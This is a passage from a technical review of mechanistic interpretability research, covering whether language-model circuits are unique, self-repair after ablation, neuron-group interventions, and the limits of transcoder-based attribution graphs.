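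A developer who wants to block a behaviour can follow Wang and colleagues in ablating the known route, checking whether the behaviour survives, and searching the ablated model for whatever replaced that route. The developer can repeat this until the behaviour disappears on the test prompts. Checking every combination of components in advance soon becomes impractical, since the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, even without counting MLP blocks.

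A fixed list of backups may not be enough either. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens with the most self-repair and, for each token, listed the ten last-layer neurons that contributed most to the repair. No neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of those tokens. A developer who disabled the neurons that compensated on one set of prompts could find that different neurons compensate on the next.

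## Whether there is a single circuit to find

People who write about "the IOI circuit" assume that GPT-2 small has only one. Researchers make the same assumption when they grade a search tool by how much of a published circuit it recovers. If quite different circuits pass the same tests, those tests give no reason to prefer the published one.

Several circuits could pass the same test for any of three reasons. The model may have separate mechanisms for the behaviour. It may have one mechanism with many dispensable connections, and each search keeps a different subset of them. Or the search may build a working circuit from parts that the intact model uses differently. Most of the disagreement is about which of these is happening.

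### Networks small enough to check everything

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of evidence single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so they used networks small enough that they could list every circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three neurons, with 18 connections in total.

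Méloux and colleagues tested two ways of looking for an explanation. The first, which circuit analysts usually use, is to find the relevant part of the network and then work out what it does. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a standalone network, kept those that always matched the full network, and tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. The second, used by other researchers, is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the activations. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. To test whether some neurons hold the result of a given step, researchers patch those neurons' activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

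| What might have been unique | What the XOR network contained |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm | Perfect matches for both of the algorithms tested |
| The location of an algorithm | 159 perfect matches in total, with several locations for each algorithm |

That makes about 45,700 explanations for 18 connections, though the counting method accounts for some of them. A circuit with one harmless extra connection seems to count as another circuit. A neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it looks like an OR gate if the cut-off is below 1 and an AND gate if it is above 1. Calling the neuron an adder would give one reading instead of two. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they are tested by intervening on the full network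 and the count leaves out any match that a broader one already covers.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. Language models have far more neurons but also learn far more tasks, so these two trends aren't enough to predict how many explanations a language model would have.

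Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which have 21 connections, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit for the whole network must end in one of these, so if the whole network has a valid circuit, it has at least 3,209. This shows that many valid circuits can exist inside a larger network, but the part they searched was still tiny.

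They leave open whether it matters that more than one circuit can be found. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be content with any explanation that works. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison is less reassuring for control. Switching formulations changes nothing in the world, but a developer who disables one of two working circuits needs to know whether the model also uses the other.

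### Two IOI circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 on purpose. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who sorted edges into ANDs and ORs.) Their search gives each edge a switch and adjusts all the switches together by gradient descent, which researchers call optimising a mask. It rewards circuits that answer correctly, have few edges and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty:

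overlap penalty = (1/|E|) × sum of pₑ over all edges e in the earlier circuit

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, and pₑ, between 0 and 1, is how far the switch for edge e is turned on. The penalty increases when the search reuses an edge, which steers it toward different edges.

On IOI this produced one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The two circuits shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges (4.1%). Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, though two random selections of the same sizes would share only about half as many edges. On eight other standard tasks, the overlap between the two circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11%, and all the circuits scored above 91%.

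They then ran the search 20 times on IOI. The circuits averaged 929 edges and were almost perfectly accurate, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Without the penalty, still only 20 edges appeared in every circuit. But requiring an edge to appear every time is a strict test. An edge that each search had a 90% chance of finding would appear in all 20 circuits only 12% of the time.

Other search methods gave unstable results too. ACDC tests the heads within a layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary, and changing the order changed the circuit. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, but by 6% when they only had to favour the right name. Choosing between two names is undemanding, so many subgraphs can probably do it.

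Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Because components add their outputs together, the logits are roughly a sum of many contributions. Different sets of contributions can have nearly the same total, just as 3 + 9 equals 5 + 7. The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with the number of edges. If there are more circuits than totals an analyst can tell apart, at least two circuits must have totals that look the same, and if there are enough more, some such pair will overlap very little. Small differences in the total don't matter as long as the same name still ranks first.

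This makes alternative circuits plausible but doesn't prove that GPT-2 has them. The proof assumes that a pruned model's logits stay close to the full model's, which is doubtful when a circuit keeps 4% of the edges. Its counting argument can also fail. It counts one edge per head or MLP block, which gives a model the size of GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶, circuits. If an analyst records one number per prompt and can distinguish only three levels of it, 100 prompts have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible outcomes, so every circuit could produce a different outcome.

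### Whether the intact model uses these circuits

Chen and colleagues say their circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which are mostly inactive until another head fails. But they tested the circuits with the rest of the model switched off. Optimising tens of thousands of switches to get correct answers is a kind of training, and it could build a working subgraph that the intact model doesn't rely on.

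Some of their own results support this objection. When they removed the first circuit's edges from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. Yet 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained, as did everything else outside the first circuit. If the second circuit were a separate mechanism running alongside the first, it should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or the second one works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

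There is good evidence that a few shared edges matter most. The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits scored over 90% on their own, so the other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit added less than 10 points. The overlap index weights every edge equally, so a low value can hide agreement on the edges that contribute most to the score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a study of how much discovered circuits vary, acknowledges this limit in its own measures and suggests that weighting the edges might reveal a stable "functional core".

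Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is dispensable. They reduced the 11 edges to three that still scored 86.7%. These run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. They searched for IOI circuits without these three edges and found none that scored above 80%. But when they separated the prompts by the order of the names, they found, for each order, good circuits that used none of the three.

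The three-edge circuit is also a good reason to take the objection seriously, because it may get the right answer from a head that lowers that answer's logit in the intact model. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which normally attend to the right name and reduce its logit. In the three-edge circuit, nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so it can't pick out a name and probably attends evenly to the whole sentence. It would then reduce the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit.

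Chen and colleagues tested these three edges in the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more, and removing any two cut it to about 31%. Taken at face value, these results mean the model relies on the edges. But once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is removed, the head can affect the answer only through the MLP block in its own layer and the components of the final layer. It isn't clear why also removing one of the head's inputs would lower accuracy by another 68 points, so this result needs independent replication.

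A more direct check would be to run the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and see whether it still finds a subgraph that solves IOI. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends null models of this kind.

### Different edges, similar function

Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges and then tested whether the differences mattered. In their main task, which is copying, the model sees a sequence of five words, a target word and ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and should produce the target. Across conditions, they varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control with a natural mix. They ran three ACDC searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

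Judging by edges alone, the models seem to handle rare and common words somewhat differently. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 0.76 on average in the smallest model and by 0.37 in the largest, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more. However, repeated searches within one band also found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches.

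The differences had little to do with word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one frequency band. These additions improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The edges found in all five recovered much less, only 14% in the largest model. This supports the suspicion that Chen and colleagues' rule of counting only edges present in every run makes circuits look more different than they are.

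The majority core can be about as large as a typical circuit. On a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, such cores had 28 to 367 edges, depending on the model, and the circuits averaged 30 to 386. Taking a vote among several searches removed the peculiarities of each search.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the model's internal state at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The swaps worked best in late layers (the last layer in two models), where the state already contains the answer. They therefore show that the answer has the same format for rare and common words, but not that the model computed it in the same way.

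Failing to find a difference is informative only if the tests could have found one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the model used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a sharp separation, though they might miss a subtler one in an ordinary language model.

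The copying circuits are not quite interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common ones, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges. Their study also changed very little about the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* varied the wording or structure of the prompts, and a circuit found on one variant was faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

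Scoring can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Edge-level scoring keeps only the selected edges, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. The edges shared by all five conditions form a deliberately incomplete circuit, and source-level scoring raised its accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. The full circuits in the largest model had little room to gain because they already averaged 88% at edge level. Source-level scoring can also lower a circuit's score, as it did for the original IOI circuit in the retest by Miller and colleagues.

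These results seem to conflict with those of Mahale, who called circuits for a single task "functionally uncorrelated". One reason is that Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words, keeping the search method and ablation fixed and using one threshold per model. Mahale also varied the analyst's settings, so some of the circuits were answers to different questions.

The studies also measured agreement differently. Mahale reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, on a scale where 0 means that two circuits get the same prompts right no more often than chance and 1 means that they agree perfectly. Bayat Makou and colleagues reported that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, but did not correct for chance. Their circuits averaged between 88% and 96% accuracy in the four larger models. If two circuits made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on 79% of prompts at 88% accuracy and on 92%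 at 96% accuracy. So these circuits may also have agreed little more than chance would predict, and the conflict between the studies may be smaller than it appears.

Unrelated mistakes don't prove that the mechanisms are different, because they could come from edges that each search happens to keep around a common core. Testing the edges that most of Mahale's circuits share, if there are enough of them, would help show whether the mistakes do. Similarly, Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search is unstable and that many subgraphs can pass the same tests, but not that their models contain several independent routes. They say that establishing that the routes exist would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

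### How much of a neuron group is needed

Published demonstrations often involve only a small group of neurons. A 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, which argued that many individual neurons are already interpretable, included one such demonstration. The open model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 91%.

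This account of the demonstration comes from Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a small single-author study. The comparison with random neurons shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether a different group would also work. Yavuz could not run such a large model, so the study used groups of 12 neurons in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

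The main experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz overwrote 12 selected neurons with the values they take when the question is only who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Overwriting 12 random neurons never did this. The smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

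Two such subsets can exist without two mechanisms, simply because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 and overwriting any one of 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. Overwriting any five will flip the answer, and the 12 contain many pairs of fives with no neuron in common. If the lead is 4 and the neurons' effects are the same, it takes nine to flip the answer, and any two sets of nine must share at least six.

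Yavuz's results fit this picture fairly well. The neurons' effects were roughly additive. Separate subsets flipped the answer in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some results, so this pattern needs testing on new questions. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the logits, without checking what the models would write.

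Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the random-neuron test without holding any information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the lead barely changed. The values were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model needs rather than information about a particular capital.

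The groups for the two-step questions were more specific, with much less effect on unrelated questions. But overwriting them with values from an unrelated question also reduced the right answer's lead considerably, so part of their effect was general disruption. According to Yavuz, Goodfire does not say in its public account how it removed its 18 neurons. If it set them to zero, the comparison with random neurons can't rule out that they too supplied a constant signal. Replacing their values with those from other riddles would test this.

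## What replacement models and attribution graphs cannot show

Most of the circuits discussed so far consist of architectural components (attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons), which are hard to interpret because many of them do several unrelated jobs. Anthropic's attribution graphs, the source of the rhyming and chocolate cases, instead trace features in a second network trained to imitate the MLP blocks of the first. These features are easier to interpret, but an analyst then has to show that the second network works in the same way as the original.

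### How an attribution graph is made

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. It starts with a transcoder, a network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using a very large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP block at layer ℓ is

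ŷ(ℓ) = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W(k→ℓ) a(k)

where a(k) lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds what those features write to layer ℓ. Training penalises the gap between predicted and true outputs, and it also penalises feature activity, which keeps the number of active features small.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token, and its reconstruction error is 21.7%. The largest for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active, and its error is 11.5%.

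Analysts build the replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks. Errors in early layers disturb later layers, and for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement, but that figure is not comparable because it comes from a different model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and from prompts taken from the tasks under study.

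To study one prompt, the analysts build a "local" replacement model. They run the original model, measure what the transcoder gets wrong at each layer and token position, and add the differences back as error nodes. They also copy the attention patterns and the LayerNorm divisors from the original run and hold them fixed. The local model then gives exactly the original output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoder misses. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features are useful, since a transcoder with useless features would match just as well, with larger error nodes.

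Holding all this fixed makes the influence of one active feature on another linear. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by a constant for that pair on that prompt, and the weights of the incoming edges add up to the target's total input. If a feature receives +3 from one feature, −0.5 from another and +1 from an error node, its input is 3.5. An edge combines all the paths from source to target that run through the residual stream and attention heads without passing through another feature.

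An attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and keeps those responsible for about 80% of that influence. It then prunes the edges, typically keeping about one in 500. Analysts read examples of text that activates each remaining feature, label it, and merge features with similar roles into a "supernode". Finally, they change some of these features in the original model to check whether the effects agree with the graph.

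### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The Dallas example shows what such a graph contains. The prompt reads "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completes it with "Austin". In the simplified graph by Lindsey and colleagues, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. Texas and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin", which raises the logit of the answer. The full graph also has the shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

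Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals.

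The researchers then traced the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Similar swaps worked with other places, although for some that were not US states, the new features had to be activated more strongly.

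The swap shows that the state features can control the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on them. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut was presumably still promoting "Austin", and the intervention only had to outweigh it. To change an output, Ameisen and colleagues also often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values instead of just removing them by setting them to zero, and they often switched on new features at well above their usual strength. They suspect this is necessary because the interventions capture only part of the mechanisms.

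The direct edge from Dallas to Austin is also hard to interpret. It means only that no other transcoder feature lies between the two on that path. The model may have learned an association between the two cities, or the transcoder may have compressed several steps of the original computation into one.

### What is lost along the way

Attribution graphs are computed with attention patterns held fixed, so they can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why a head attended there. Earlier research on induction heads had explained this for much smaller models: the earlier "Sally" follows "Aunt", which is also the current word. On a multiple-choice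 question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't explain how the model picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made the graph "essentially useless".

Reconstruction error causes a different kind of gap, because error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and mixed capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Being unable to trace responses to unusual inputs is a serious weakness for safety work, where those inputs are often the ones that matter.

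The graph also leaves out inactive features by default, though a feature's inactivity can determine the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin" and including any feature active on either prompt. This works if the analyst already suspects what was suppressed, but there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

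Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, because the transcoder had split the concept into features that each covered only some of the prompts. Larger transcoders reduce reconstruction error but split concepts further. In a related failure, specific features take over part of a general one, leaving a feature for, say, "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Splitting makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because different features may play the same role in each.

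Pruning makes the graph readable at a measurable cost. The completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph, with error nodes and pruned nodes counting against it. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the scores were:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
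| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the published diagrams because they omit the "boring" parts. Other feature circuits also leave parts out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the small circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted in an earlier study of sparse features had a faithfulness of just 0.21.

Grouping and labelling features depend on the analyst's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method handled all the cases they needed. They also made mistakes when they labelled addition features from ordinary text, even though they could check these features against every pair of two-digit numbers. For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as a harmful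 request, are presumably less accurate, and there is no complete table of cases to correct them. These problems help explain why the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

Each attribution graph describes a single prompt. Analysts could in principle read the fixed weights between features to learn how they interact on all prompts, but millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs with large weights are never active together, so the weights between them have no effect. Filtering out such pairs makes the remaining connections easier to interpret, but it also removes cases where one feature reliably silences another. But when Ameisen and colleagues considered only the features active on 10,000 addition problems, most of the connections made sense.

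### Why some interventions cannot fail

Interventions in the original model are meant to catch these errors, but a technique called constrained patching can make the graph's most direct predictions come out right automatically. Suppose an analyst suppresses a feature A that reads at layer 1 and writes to many later layers. Changing A's output separately at every layer could count the same effect twice, since the MLP output at layer 3 may already depend on the one at layer 2. The analyst therefore chooses a last layer for the intervention, say layer 5, calculates once how the MLP outputs up to that layer would change without A, and fixes them at the resulting values.

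No MLP block up to layer 5 can now respond to the change, and attention patterns stay fixed too. If feature B reads the stream at the end of this range, its input must fall by exactly the amount on the edge from A to B, because the experiment adds up the same fixed weights that the analyst used to draw the edge. This fall is therefore guaranteed and is no evidence that the graph is right.

The later effects of an intervention test the graph. If the graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer, then suppressing A should weaken C and the answer as well as B, but it might not. In the Dallas case, the fall in the Texas features may have been an automatic result of the intervention, depending on the layers involved, but the switch to another state capital was not. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

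The analyst has some freedom even in these tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several choices for the last layer and kept the one with the largest effect. They also usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether other groups went up or down.

The broader measurements are mixed. The researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Each intervention covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so the method itself probably produced some of this agreement.

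Another test compared how the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same small change. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. At 0.8, even the best rescaling of the predicted response would miss 36% of the true response's squared size. Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially on the size of the response. The test held attention patterns fixed in both models, so it leaves out errors that would arise when attention responds to the change. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy for effects a few layers away than for long chains of effects.

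### The same output from a different computation

A transcoder could have no reconstruction error on its training data and still be misleading, because it learns to reproduce outputs and different computations can produce the same output. Researchers call a replacement mechanistically faithful if it also uses the same mechanism as the original.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which the right mechanism is known. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using

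|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each number is processed separately. A transcoder trained on random lists, in which many entries are zero, finds this solution. Olah then made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises p as a whole and outputs p. The original network has no such feature and doesn't treat p as special.

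The extra feature has the form p × ReLU(λ p·x − b), where λ and b are numbers set in training. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature is 1 when the input is p, and it writes 1 in each of the first three places. This is the correct output, and it takes one active feature instead of three, so the penalty on activity favours it. If the first input rises to 1.2, the original network returns (1.2, 1, 1, …), but this feature alone writes (1.2, 1.2, 1.2, …). The replacement therefore makes the second and third outputs depend on the first input. An attribution graph for p would show this false dependence, and the reconstruction error would not reveal it.

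Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the original network's Jacobian, the table of how each output responds to small changes in each input, as well as its outputs. In the original network, each output responds only to its own input. Adding this requirement removed the false feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. The method may not transfer easily to language models. A transcoder can learn to meet this kind of target without computing its outputs the way the original does, and if a model stores features in superposition, part of its Jacobian is interference that a transcoder shouldn't copy. Olah describes the work as preliminary and asks readers to hold all of its claims with low confidence.

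Olah defends transcoders by pointing out that each one replaces only one step. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same final list, but if their results also had to match after every operation, they would probably be the same algorithm. This defence is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because an early feature can write directly to a later layer's output without using the intermediate result.

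Another toy model shows how this can turn a deep circuit into a sum of shallow ones. Researchers set a network's weights by hand so that, given four inputs of +1 or −1, it reports whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The answer i is 1 only when both pairs differ, so the second layer has to use the results of the first.

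The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough penalty on activity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table instead of the two-step computation. Four first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is 1 and wrote that answer straight into the second layer's output, and four more handled the remaining inputs. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept the two steps.

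An intervention distinguishes the network from its replacement. If an analyst erases e, f, g and h after the first layer, the original network always outputs 0. The replacement still outputs 1 for the four inputs in its table, because its first-layer features have already produced that output.

The training penalty explains why training favors the lookup table. In the method that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty for a feature depends on the combined length of everything it writes. A feature that writes one unit to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4, while two features that write one unit each have a total of 2. Using one early feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty than using an early one and a late one. However, this table covers only 16 inputs, and a language model's inputs are so varied that similar tables would often be too large to learn.

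Ameisen and colleagues found a possible real example in the 18-layer model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen activating one for Denmark, and the two groups then strengthening each other across layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen features into a few early ones, and the exchange with Denmark disappeared from the graph. Paths from the prompt to the answer averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. If the original model contains the exchange, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism, though it is easier to read.

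*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* found that a particular kind of circuit was missing from the smallest model. It treats the 98.7% agreement between the replacement model's outputs and the original's as ruling out poor decomposition as the reason. That agreement makes large output errors unlikely on the prompts tested, but a replacement that used a different mechanism could agree just as often.

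### Replication on a known circuit

Researchers can check a transcoder by applying it to a behaviour already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The original analysis, by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien, found MLP neurons that respond to the starting year by promoting later years and suppressing earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, and its replacement model reached a token accuracy of 59%.

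Goodfire traced a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features with the greatest influence on the ten most likely answers. To see what each feature does, Goodfire then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and measured how strongly the feature promoted every possible ending year.

The results were partly reassuring. Several of the most influential features promoted large numbers and became active just before larger numbers in ordinary text, and the method found them without the elaborate experiments of the original analysis. However, the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted ending years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote "62" after "90". Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. One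 influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

The transcoder also had features with no clear counterpart in the earlier work. One promoted even years when the starting year was odd. In ordinary text, it was active just before the second half of a contrast, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites.

These differences don't show which account is closer to what GPT-2 does. The original analysts combined results from many prompts, while Goodfire chose its features from one prompt with the starting year 11, which favours features specific to that year. Goodfire then selected the clearest examples by hand. It also measured each feature in isolation, and for several features the measurements didn't match the text examples. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that transcoders find relevant features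 than that they recover the known mechanism.

### Tracing attention

Anthropic's researchers have since filled in part of the missing explanation of attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe the model's state at the query and key positions in terms of features. A head's attention score, which measures how well the two match, then becomes a sum over pairs:

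score = sum of (query feature i with key feature j) over all pairs + bias and error terms

A large positive term means that two features together draw the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so an analyst knows which scores to examine.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other typical names for an aunt. When they froze the attention of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suspect that the other heads had been compensating, which is the self-repair seen in ablation experiments.

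In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to the right option because "correct answer" features were active there. Interventions on these features supported this account, which is a clear improvement on a graph that traced "B" only to the letter B. But error nodes still hid part of the computation that identified 1945 as correct.

Using this method, the researchers also found something unexpected in how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. The model didn't appear to recall the banana's colour first and then compare. Changing "yellow" features to "red" ones in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

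In the extension, Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to features of the residual stream at every layer, because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. As a result, influences through MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study. The scores also don't fully explain where a head attends, because positions compete for its attention, and analysts still have to look for the important competitors by hand. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an interactive tool for investigating attention heads.

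### Going back to neurons

Another response is to draw the graph between the model's own neurons instead of using a trained substitute. Neurons are part of the original computation, so they can't be artefacts of training a transcoder. The main objection has been that the graph would involve too many neurons and that they would be too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes the first point, as its title indicates.

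Some transcoder features may be little more than neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. It used a version of the Jacobian comparison that Olah proposed, measuring how closely the transcoders' responses to small input changes matched those of the original MLP blocks. A perfect match scores 1. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than plain neurons. Features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' score, while the other features scored only about 0.1 in most layers.

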